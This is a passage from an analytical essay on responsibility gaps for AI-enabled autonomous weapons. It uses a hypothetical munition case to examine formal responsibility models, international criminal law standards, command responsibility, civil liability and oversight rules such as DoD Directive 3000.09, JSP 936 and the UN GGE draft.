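The commander could have prevented it too, given what the developers had already done, because

∃l ¬(r ∧ l).

Both are therefore responsible, so there is no gap. Responsibility is spread between them, as it is when two factories poison a river that either could have saved by not polluting it.

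The verdict would be the same if the commander knew the town figure, or if the developers did not. All sixteen combinations of understanding and answerability for a programmer and a commander produce the same table, because it includes only what people can do, not what they believe. The table therefore shows that a lack of options does not cause a gap in the programmer–commander case, but a gap could still exist for another reason.

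We can include the commander's ignorance by changing the options. Suppose the army will attack the town unless someone objects, and the commander will object only if the developers warn him. The trucks are safe only if the developers choose to send a warning and the commander chooses to heed warnings. Jiang and Naumov discuss a similarly structured decision, in which a prisoner on death row lives only if a clemency board and then the governor both support him. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible for the execution by their definition. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, since the governor might have refused, and the governor cannot overrule the board. Likewise, if the developers send no warning, neither they nor the commander could have guaranteed the trucks' safety.

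In the companion paper *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) look for someone who is responsible for the gap itself. If a conference chair assigns a reviewer to a paper and he does not review it, he is responsible. If the chair assigned nobody, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that gap. They call this second-order responsibility. The developers have it in the second version of the truck example, because if they had warned the commander, he would have been responsible for any trucks the munitions hit. An official who accepts the munition and assigns nobody to teach crews about towns has it too.

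Jiang and Naumov prove that when people act once each, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at some level, and the number of levels needed never exceeds the number of people. In a long chain, however, the only person responsible may not answer for the ten burnt-out trucks themselves, but only for failing to ensure that someone else would be responsible for a third person's failure.

The main alternative Jiang and Naumov discuss is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. In the version with the missing warning, that group is the developers and the commander. This is the ministry and contractor again, but limited to the people needed to prevent the harm. They object that the group's members can keep passing the blame to one another.

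Gaps can also be hard to find in advance. Ten people who each make one yes-or-no decision can produce 1,024 combinations of decisions. Jiang and Naumov show that, on standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can check every group decision procedure of this kind for gaps.

Both papers base their definition on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 in order to reject it. Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, from which the tracing condition comes, also does not require that a person could have done otherwise. So proving that nobody could have guaranteed a better outcome does not prove that nobody had guidance control.

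### The "accountability horizon"

A preprint, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claims that beyond a certain level of machine autonomy, no legitimate way of assigning responsibility to individuals exists. It considers groups of people and AI agents and imposes four requirements on any division of responsibility:

- Only those who causally affected an outcome can have a share.
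- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- At least one share must be more than trivial.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The proof concerns feedback loops in which people and machines keep reacting to one another. Λ is the lowest autonomy of any machine in the loop, where autonomy combines how far a machine acts outside human approval with how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisors' beliefs. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has k members, their shares of responsibility can then add up to at most k(1 − Λ), which is less than 100% whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/k. In a loop of three with an autonomy of 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 90%, so at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

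The theorem does not cover the truck example, in which influence runs one way, from the developers to the commander to the munition. It might cover a swarm that adapts to its operators' reactions while they adapt to it, but only if each machine's behaviour is a mixture of a part that follows human wishes and a part that does not, and the feedback loop between them settles into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theory on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent.

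The argument depends mostly on the requirement about foresight, which is doubtful. Suppose the developers launched the munitions over the town themselves, knowing everything. The chance of ten or more mistakes was about 56%, so under this requirement their share of the responsibility for that outcome could not exceed 56%. At least 44% of the responsibility would be missing, even though nobody else was involved and there was no feedback loop or ignorance. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that, below their threshold, the foresight of everyone who contributed adds up to at least 100%. But a person who knowingly takes a risk can be fully responsible for the result even if it was unlikely. For example, someone who fires a revolver at a stranger with only one of its six chambers loaded, and kills him, is not just one-sixth responsible for his death.

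Tibebu and Shemtaga add that the impossibility disappears if the requirement is only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. A defence ministry would meet that requirement for every strike its weapons carried out, whether or not it had learned anything about towns.

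## What a criminal court would have to prove against each person

An international criminal court tries individuals, even where a philosopher might blame a whole ministry. For each defendant, it must establish a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). Suppose a prosecutor takes the commander in the truck example, and then one of the developers, to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes under a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute. The commander knew only the desert figure and never saw the annex where the developers had recorded the town figure.

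### Intent, recklessness and negligence

A commander who sends munitions over a town because he wants to destroy civilian trucks intends the harm. Many legal systems also treat the harm as intended if he has another aim but is practically certain that civilians will die. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial risk to civilians, and negligent if he does not notice the risk but should have. Some countries, including Germany, use dolus eventualis, which means foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it, and which overlaps with recklessness.

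Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A defendant intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Negligence does not meet this standard.

The UN tribunal that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars applied a different text, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully". In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. Bo notes in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that the tribunal accepted recklessness for indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction. Whether recklessness is enough at the ICC remains debated.

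Seixas Nunes (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, thinks the International Criminal Court (ICC) could accept dolus eventualis, meaning that the accused foresaw the risk of a crime and accepted it. He relies on an early ICC decision in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, which he reads as leaving room for that standard. Later ICC judges rejected it, first in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2009 and then at Lubanga's own trial in 2012, so a prosecutor there would be unwise to rely on it.

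The standard makes a large difference in the truck example. If the commander had known the town figure, he would have been practically certain that at least one of the 50 flagged vehicles was civilian. But each vehicle, taken alone, was probably military. The outcome could therefore largely depend on whether the judges saw the launch as one attack on 50 vehicles or as 50 separate attacks, and the Rome Statute does not settle this.

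### The commander

The obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. According to Bo, international courts have treated indiscriminate attacks as a form of this crime, so the prosecutor need not show that the commander wanted civilians dead. But the commander believed that 97% of the flagged vehicles were military. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, excludes responsibility if it means the defendant lacked the required state of mind. If the commander saw the words "desert trials" and carelessly never asked about towns, he may deserve moral blame, but he still did not know what the munitions would do.

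Even the commander who had read the town figure could argue in his defence that he aimed only at military vehicles and that a munition that is right four times out of five can distinguish them from civilian ones. The prosecutor would answer that he knew about ten of the 50 would be civilian. It's hard to predict which argument would win.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the targets are military, and to choose weapons that keep civilian harm to a minimum. A commander who never asks how his weapon performs in towns may well breach this duty. However, Seixas Nunes points out that the war crimes provisions do not make it a crime to fail to take these precautions, although such failures can help to prove intent.

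In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had mistaken the embassy for a military supply office. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor attributed the mistake to inadequate databases and to the assumption that their contents were accurate. As Seixas Nunes recounts, the CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers. The committee did not hold the aircrew responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to charge senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. The commander in the truck example could make the same argument about the test centre.

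Seixas Nunes cites James Kraska's stricter view that commanders should answer directly for an autonomous weapon that turns out to be indiscriminate, because armed forces routinely hold them to account for events beyond their immediate control. That reasoning is a reasonable basis for removing an officer from his post, but a poor one for convicting him of a war crime. Military law also offers intermediate charges. In the United States, for example, a court martial can convict a soldier of dereliction of duty for negligence, which would suit the commander who overlooked "desert trials" much better than a war crime charge.

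Additional Protocol I requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But lawyers have not settled whether an operator who watches the munitions after launch can commit a war crime by failing to do so. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a weapon programmed to attack military targets that instead attacks a bus full of civilians, while its operator fails to suspend the attack. The operator may not have perceived the danger, or may have seen it and let the attack continue.

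Bo argued in 2021 that even dolus eventualis would often be too demanding a standard when people work with autonomous systems. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she reasons that autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide, and so affects whether they have the required state of mind. An operator watching the town on a display he trusts may never think "these could be civilians", but a prosecutor would have to prove that he did.

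### Command responsibility without a human subordinate

Because Article 30 is so demanding, a prosecutor might turn to command responsibility, which holds superiors responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, quoted in Scherer's *Who's to Blame (Part 4)* (2016), applies to superiors who knew of a breach, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that one was happening or imminent, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 adds that commanders must make sure their troops know the law and must act against breaches. Article 28 of the Rome Statute goes further by covering a military commander who "should have known" of the crimes, a standard close to negligence.

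Command responsibility is hard to apply to a machine, however. *Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, identifies four obstacles. The most basic is that a subordinate must have committed a crime. A munition cannot commit one because it has no intentions.

A commander must also have had reason to know what was coming. Under the case law that Human Rights Watch describes, he need not investigate until he receives information alarming enough to justify it. The organisation asks whether one robot's mistake would count as a warning about every robot with the same software. It probably should, since identical copies, unlike soldiers in the same unit, are likely to share a fault. But 20 faultless attacks in the desert would not alarm anyone. The commander has no notice until somebody tells him how the weapon performs in towns or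 inspects the wrecks there. Human Rights Watch warns that a weapon could cause repeated harm during such an "accountability-free period".

The remaining obstacles concern control. A commander cannot punish a munition, and may be unable to stop it in time because it acts too quickly or the communications link has failed. The second obstacle is weaker in the truck example, because the commander could have chosen not to launch the munitions.

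All four obstacles arise from treating the weapon like a soldier. If it is a tool, command responsibility does not apply to it, and the prosecutor must again meet the requirements of Article 30. The doctrine still applies to a general whose human subordinates commit crimes, so it would cover one who learned that the commander was knowingly using the munitions to kill civilians and did nothing. But if the commander is innocent because he did not know the town figure, he has committed no crime that the general could have prevented.

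Seixas Nunes proposes treating the people who design and program a weapon's mission as de facto commanders, since they have the knowledge and much of the real power. This would fit a contractor who sets the target criteria on the night of an attack. It is less convincing for the developers in the truck example, who cannot order a launch or call one off. They also have no human subordinates in the attack, so the lack of a subordinate's crime would still be a problem.

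### The developer

In Bo's view, programmers have enough causal control over a harm to be criminally responsible for it only if they were able to understand and foresee the risk and preventing it was part of their job (their "functional obligations", in her term). She connects this to the tracing condition, though she restates only its requirement of understanding.

In her view, a programmer might be responsible if a badly designed algorithm causes a weapon to misidentify targets. The programmer would probably not be responsible for mistakes by outside workers who labelled the training data, for a failed communications link, or for an enemy's unforeseeable change of tactics. If the weapon is hacked, it matters whether the programmer could have foreseen the attack and protected the weapon against it.

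The developers in the truck example had measured the error, so a prosecutor could easily prove foresight. Proving that they had a duty to warn officers would be harder if the contract left manuals and training to the army, because they could say that the warning was somebody else's task. The division of work that kept the error figure from the commander would then also help protect the developers in court.

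Causation is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The trucks would have survived without the developers' classifier, but they would also have survived without the munition's fuel, so legal systems add further tests. Under the American Model Penal Code, the test is whether the result was within the risk that the defendant knew or should have known about. Under some German theories, it is whether the defendant unlawfully created or increased a risk that the rule was meant to prevent. The developers had measured the same risk that materialised. They could argue that the commander's free decision broke the chain of causation. But on one theory that Bo discusses, an intervening act doesn't break the chain if the defendant contributed to it, and the commander launched partly because the developers had not made sure he was warned.

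The Rome Statute applies only if the conduct takes place in the context of an armed conflict and is associated with it, but a developer may have finished the classifier two years before the war, in a country at peace. Bo replies that programmers may update a weapon during the fighting, and that their control continues until the weapon's behaviour reveals the effects of their decisions. The point about updates is persuasive. If the developers retrained the classifier during the war and made it less accurate in towns, that act would be closely connected with the conflict. The point about control is less persuasive when a developer can no longer change the finished product. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the attack must occur in the conflict but earlier contributions to it need not.

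The greatest obstacle to convicting the developer is her state of mind. She did not want civilians to die and did not know that the army would use the munition over a town, so she was not aware that the mistakes would occur. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, a prosecutor could call her reckless for delivering it without a prominent warning. She could cite the annex as evidence that she had not disregarded the risk. Failing to warn is also an omission, which is normally criminal only if the person had a legal duty to act. Bo treats missing instructions and warnings as negligence and accepts that a programmer's negligence cannot amount to a war crime. Bo warns that if recklessness does not count either, programmers will escape criminal responsibility in most of the cases people expect.

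The verdict would be different if the developer had hidden the town figure hoping that civilians would die. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through somebody else, even if that person is innocent. Charging the honest developer with aiding the commander would not work, because the Statute requires a helper to act for the purpose of facilitating a crime, and the commander may not have committed one.

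### The Uber test car and the "moral crumple zone"

There is more experience with self-driving cars. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming television on a mobile device. The US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both Vasquez and Uber, including that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside crosswalks. As Bo recounts, the criminal investigation of Uber ended in March 2019, but prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligently causing the death. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' supervised probation.

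Bo considers the case typical of a tendency to hold the users of autonomous vehicles responsible rather than the people who program them. These users can become the "moral crumple zones" that Devitt warned about. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term, took it from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public attention focused on the operators and pilots.

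Vasquez is an imperfect example because a safety driver who watches television is at fault, whatever the software does. But people are poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and Uber designed both the test and her job.

Like Vasquez, the commander is the person nearest the machine, but he would probably fare better at the ICC than she did in Arizona. Arizona can convict someone whose carelessness kills, whereas the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer is more likely to take the blame for the system's failure in the press or in a disciplinary hearing, as the Patriot tactical director nearly did after Nathan White's death.

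### Whether the law has a gap

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, thinks existing law leaves a serious gap. Its 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, applies the argument from an earlier report to systems that use AI, whose "black box" processes operators cannot understand. Both reports rely heavily on weapons being unpredictable. In the truck example, the weapon is predictable, at least to its developers, but convicting anyone is still difficult.

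Victims could try to sue instead of waiting for a prosecutor. Human Rights Watch examined American law, which is unusually favourable to plaintiffs, and found that they would have little chance of winning. The government is immune from suits over combat and over harm abroad. A contractor is generally immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not deliberately hide a danger that it knew about and the government did not. The developers' annex could therefore protect them if it reached the army. Even if they had withheld it, a separate immunity for combat would probably defeat the claim. Relatives of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 could not sue the United States, and the same immunity protected the manufacturer of the air defence weapon on the Vincennes.

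The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2016 to deal with this. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Under her proposal, a state would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no individual had committed a crime. She did not want to make negligence a war crime instead, writing that "every commander would be a war criminal" if commanders were indirectly liable for negligence in war.

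War torts would help the families of the people in the trucks, and would give a ministry a financial reason to circulate the town figure. Human Rights Watch objects to a similar idea, compensation without proof of fault, arguing that payment is not accountability because it neither condemns anyone nor recognises that the victims were wronged. It also doubts that many governments would agree to pay. But since criminal trials seem unlikely to convict anyone in the truck example, compensation may be the most the families can realistically get.

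Others think the existing rules are adequate. The Australian lawyer Carrie McDougall argued in 2019 that whether states can use these weapons lawfully should be settled before worrying about an accountability gap, and that existing law can deal with those who use them unlawfully. The United States and Russia are among the governments that have defended existing law in the UN talks. A post by Geneva's Graduate Institute reports an apparent consensus among delegations there that legal responsibility will lie with humans. That position excludes machines as defendants, but it does not help a prosecutor prove what a particular human knew.

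Kevin Jon Heller accepts that there will be responsibility gaps but denies that they are special, because soldiers using ordinary weapons also make mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes that such gaps are inevitable.

Heller's comparison is somewhat persuasive. A law that acquits people who make honest mistakes is working as intended, and it would be odd to say that every acquittal reveals a gap. The disagreement is partly about whether carelessness in war should be a crime. Seixas Nunes wants courts to accept dolus eventualis, which would make it easier to convict a commander who knew the town figure, and perhaps a developer who foresaw the deaths and accepted them. It would not make it possible to convict a commander who never imagined that the figure could be different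 in towns. He could be convicted only of a crime of negligence, and only if he had some reason to ask.

### State responsibility and weapons reviews

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court convicts anyone. Human Rights Watch agrees that the state that used an autonomous weapon would be relatively easy to hold responsible.

In June 1998, piloted Eritrean aircraft bombed a civilian neighbourhood in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The commission that later decided claims between the two countries thought crews might have loaded the same wrong targeting data into two aircraft's computers, and it described the programmers and pilots as "utterly inexperienced". It still held Eritrea liable because Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions. In the truck example, the ministry would also struggle to say it had taken all feasible precautions, because the town figure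 was in its own files.

Holding the state responsible does not identify who should have passed the figure on. Governments also mostly bring these claims against each other, so the families may depend on their own government to pursue one, and it may prefer to give up the claim in exchange for something else. If the army has bombed its own citizens, perhaps no other government will take up their case.

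Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A lawyer reviewing the munition could ask for test results from towns and approve it only for open desert.

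Seixas Nunes argues that commanders should also learn a weapon's strengths and weaknesses from such reviews. Article 36 does not require this, so a state can complete a thorough review and never share the findings with the officer who launches the weapon. The article also doesn't make it a crime to ignore the result. A review of the original classifier may be a poor guide to a retrained version, so a state that doesn't treat a major update as a new weapon could rely on an outdated approval.

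### Charges and missing elements

The table lists the charges that seem most plausible in different versions of the truck example, assuming that the conflict is international and that a court has jurisdiction.

| Person | What the person knew | Possible charge | Missing or doubtful element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander who saw only "97%" | The desert figure, which he applied everywhere | Directing an attack against civilians | Intent and knowledge; probably not even negligent |
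| Commander who saw "97% in desert trials" | The same figure, with a reason to ask about towns | Dereliction of duty under military law | Perhaps nothing, but a war crimes charge would lack intent and knowledge |
| Commander who read the town figure | That about ten of the 50 flagged vehicles would be civilian | Directing an attack against civilians, in the form of an indiscriminate attack | Whether the attack was indiscriminate, and whether his near-certainty about the whole launch is enough |
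| Operator who watched the attack | Possibly that the munitions were hitting civilian trucks | War crime by omission | Proof that he recognised the danger, and a settled rule that failing to stop an attack counts |
| The commander's superior | No more than the commander | Command responsibility | A crime by a subordinate |
| Developer | The town figure, but not the army's plans | Taking part in a war crime | Intent; perhaps also a duty to warn and a link to the conflict |
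| Official who cut the course | That the course no longer covered towns, though he believed the manual did | Dereliction of duty under military or civil service rules | Negligence, if his belief about the manual was reasonable |

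## Rules and checks meant to join understanding and responsibility

A criminal court hears the case after the people in the trucks are dead, and it may convict nobody. Engineers, armed forces and governments have proposed measures that apply before a launch. Some would make a weapon safer or an inquiry easier without helping in the programmer–commander case. A measure helps in that case only if it leaves at least one person who both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it.

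### Scoring the people involved

Around 2020, Simeon Calvert, Giulio Mecacci and colleagues in the Netherlands turned the tracing condition into a scoring method for automated driving. An assessor rates each person connected with a vehicle, such as the driver or a designer, on how much control they exert, how involved they are in the vehicle's operation, how well they understand it, and how well they understand their own moral responsibility for it. A driver might score highly on understanding his responsibility because he knows the law makes him liable, but poorly on understanding the car because he doesn't know that it may fail to brake for a parked lorry.

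The table applies the ratings for understanding and responsibility to the truck example. The scale from 0 to 5, the scores and the rule for combining them are invented for illustration only.

| Person | Understands the munition in towns | Expects to answer for the attack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Army tester** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Commander** | 1 | 5 | 1 |
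| **Operator** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last column gives the lower score because plenty of one quality cannot make up for a lack of the other. The weapon's overall score T is that of the best-placed person:

T = max over x of min(U(x), A(x)).

T is 2, the tester's score. The formula extends the earlier logical one to allow for degrees. An assessor who took the best score in each column separately would record two fives and see no problem. Averaging each person's scores would give the developer and the commander 3 each, which would look acceptable. If someone tells the commander the town figure, his understanding might rise to 4, which would also raise T.

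The scores apply to one setting. The commander might deserve a 4 for understanding in the desert, so an army that kept using that score after moving the munition to a town would be repeating his mistake. The assessor also has to know the town figure to see that the commander doesn't know it, because if she relied on his confidence, she would give him a 5.

A junior tester with no say in the launch could satisfy the original definition. The ratings for control and involvement could fix this, because the tester would score close to zero on control. But if control means steering the machine from moment to moment, every commander of an autonomous weapon will score badly too, even one who knows exactly what he is launching. For weapons, it would make more sense to rate whether the person can prevent or call off the attack.

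### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of responsibility that doesn't depend on an assessor's opinion. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives an operator, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to what happens. The two can differ because the operator lacks the authority to act, the machine is too opaque to control, or chance leaves his actions with little effect. He may then be fully legally responsible for a harm he did little to cause.

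An earlier measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss, gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that person's action decisive. In the truck example, the developers and the commander could each have prevented the harm alone, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. Douer and Meyer think the measure has limited value for designing systems, because it applies to a known set of actions after the event. A designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average, over many future events that nobody can predict exactly.

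They therefore use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit when p is one half, as with a fair coin, and 0 when the outcome is certain. If Z is the outcome and Y is everything the automated part of the system has sensed and concluded, the human's share of the responsibility is

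R = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows everything about the machine's side. R is 0 if the machine settles the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if knowing the machine's side doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

Suppose a modified munition requires an operator to approve each attack. The software marks half the vehicles it detects as military. The operator attacks 90% of the marked vehicles and 10% of the others, so he attacks half of all vehicles, and H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows what the software has marked can predict each decision with 90% accuracy. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. If he follows the software 99% of the time, his share falls to about 8%, although he still makes the final decision on every vehicle.

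Douer and Meyer found that a person's share of responsibility is often low even when the person performs major functions. They conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" and broad requirements for meaningful human control are misleading. An army could use their measure to identify moral crumple zones in advance. For example, if it plans to hold an operator fully accountable but his measured share is 8%, it should change either his job or its plan for holding him accountable.

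But a high share doesn't show that the person understands anything. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin for each vehicle has a share of 100%, because the software's marks don't help predict his decisions. An expert who checks every vehicle independently and always reaches the same verdict as the software has a share of 0%.

For the unmodified munition, the human share depends on which decision we count. Nobody approves its attacks once it is in the air, so the human share of each attack is zero. If we include the launch, suppose the commander launches on half of all occasions and the software would independently flag a given vehicle half the time. The munition then attacks that vehicle a quarter of the time, and H(Z) is about 0.81 bits. If the software would not flag the vehicle, it will certainly not be attacked. If the software would flag it, the outcome depends on whether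 the commander launches, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the commander's share is 0.5/0.81, or about 62%. The share is the same whether or not he has seen the town figure, as long as he launches equally often. If he sees the figure and never launches over a town again, the outcome there is certain, and the share is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

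The model also assumes that the system's behaviour stays stable over time and that whoever applies the model knows the characteristics of both the human and the machine. Nobody can use it to calculate anything about the town without already having good figures for towns.

### Limits set before launch

The scoring method and the entropy measure can reveal a problem, but neither gives the commander any information about the weapon. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* proposes a procedure that might, modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records what treatment she wants if she becomes unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would authorise an autonomous weapon's actions, and set limits on them, before deployment.

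Devitt wants people to do their careful moral reasoning about autonomous weapons beforehand, because they cannot always follow the weapons in real time or speed up their reasoning to match. Some weapons act too fast, others act so slowly that their supervisors stop paying attention, and a swarm does too many things at once. In simulations, people would watch a fast system slowed down and a slow one sped up. Decision-makers would also work with the system during development, training and exercises, and in the theatre of operations. By the end, they should be confident that the system can identify legitimate targets and that humans will be held accountable for deploying it.

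Those two requirements closely resemble the two halves of the tracing condition, and Devitt wants the same decision-makers to meet both. In the truck example, the directive might limit the munition to six hours, 20 attacks, and vehicles in open desert at least two kilometres from any settlement. To sign it, the commander would have to state where the munition may operate and on what evidence. Having to write down where the 97% figure was measured would give the commander a better chance of noticing that he has no figure for towns.

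The medical comparison also shows where the procedure could fail. A patient's signature means little if her doctor never mentioned the side effects, and the commander depends on the developers in the same way. If all the simulations take place in a desert, he will confidently sign a directive for the town in good faith. Unlike the patient, who accepts a risk to herself, he accepts one on behalf of people in trucks who have no say in it. That is a reason to demand more evidence from him than from her.

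Devitt treats the directive as a contract that also places obligations on the AI's developer, which could be its most useful feature. If a developer had to sign the section on the weapon's limits, she would know that investigators would read it in an inquiry, and she would have a reason to put what it says about towns on the first page instead of in an annex. She already understands the munition, so her signature could satisfy the tracing condition even before the commander read the document.

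The chapter leaves much to later work, including the legal requirements and the operational limits for each weapon. It describes the signatories as people with the authority to decide, who consult experts. An army could therefore let officers sign a directive for a weapon that only the experts understand, unless it tested the officers. The army would also need a rule that a directive lapses when developers change the software, because limits based on the old classifier may be wrong for the new one.

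### Named officers

The British Ministry of Defence has put more weight on naming the people responsible. JSP 936, its November 2024 rule on dependable AI, requires the main defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their organisations apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. One of these principles requires human responsibility for an AI system to be clear, and another requires the relevant people to appropriately understand the system and its outputs.

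Different people can satisfy these two principles. If the developers and testers are the "relevant people" for understanding and the commander is the responsible human, the truck example might satisfy both. Appointing the senior officer does not automatically give one person both understanding and responsibility. He oversees many projects from a distance and knows only what his staff tell him about how the munition performs in towns. His appointment mostly adds a second person, besides the commander, who expects to answer for the weapon.

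Unlike the tester and the commander, however, he can refuse to let a project continue until the figures for each setting are in the training course. He would then be taking the second-order responsibility that Jiang and Naumov call for, by making sure that somebody is properly responsible for the launch. But if he sees his task as only checking that a project has filled in its ethics forms, he may approve a munition whose forms record the training as complete even though the course lacks those figures.

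### The American directive

The United States has had a rule specifically for these weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Department of Defense revised the directive in January 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* still uses the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, which is only weak evidence that no later revision has replaced it.

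The 2023 version requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and further testing when the system changes. Weapons must keep to the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend, and must stop or request further instructions if they cannot. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

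The directive thus places the duty to understand the weapon on the people who decide whether to use it. In the truck example, the commander would have a strong case that he should have been given the figure for towns, because the army would have had to test the munition in towns if it expected to fight there, and then teach him the results.

Yet a service could meet these requirements on paper and still send him out with only the desert figure. The directive sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define how realistic a test must be. It requires training, but it doesn't require a check before each launch that the commander knows how the weapon performs in that place. The department deliberately keeps "appropriate" flexible, arguing that the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. The Patriot programme also had operational tests and training standards, but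 its training didn't cover the problem even though its testers had found it.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They could ask whether the annex had reached the training school. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and some systems are exempt. The exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks would probably cover Patriot. The directive is also an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it and outsiders have little means of enforcing it. If a supplier tries to set its own limits by contract, as Anthropic did, the department may refuse them.

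### Who has to understand the weapon under the UN texts

The expert group in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS, has spent years on wording that would apply to every country in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The accountability section of its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It would require states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and to be able to investigate incidents internally.

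A different section of the draft deals with understanding. States "should" ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. They are to do this by testing it, including in realistic simulations, and by giving guidance and training to operators and the chain of command. In the truck example, the army had tested the munition in towns and trained the commander. The draft does not specifically require the test results to reach the people being trained.

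Two other provisions come closer to joining understanding with responsibility. The draft lists training in a weapon's capabilities and limitations under the expected circumstances of use as a way to promote accountability. Under another measure, states should ensure that a weapon's effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". This is the nearest the draft comes to the tracing condition. The developers could anticipate ten mistaken attacks, but they were not responsible for the use, and the commander who was responsible anticipated one or two. On a strict reading, the attack on the town would go against this recommendation. But "those responsible" is plural, so a government could argue that the commander and the test centre together anticipated the effects well enough.

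Under the draft, states should also review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because it makes the rule too permissive. For example, an official who looked only at the retrained munition's unchanged overall result could call that update insignificant.

### From "understood" to "can be understood"

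The wording changed in 2026. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists further drafts from June, July and 3 September, followed by the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

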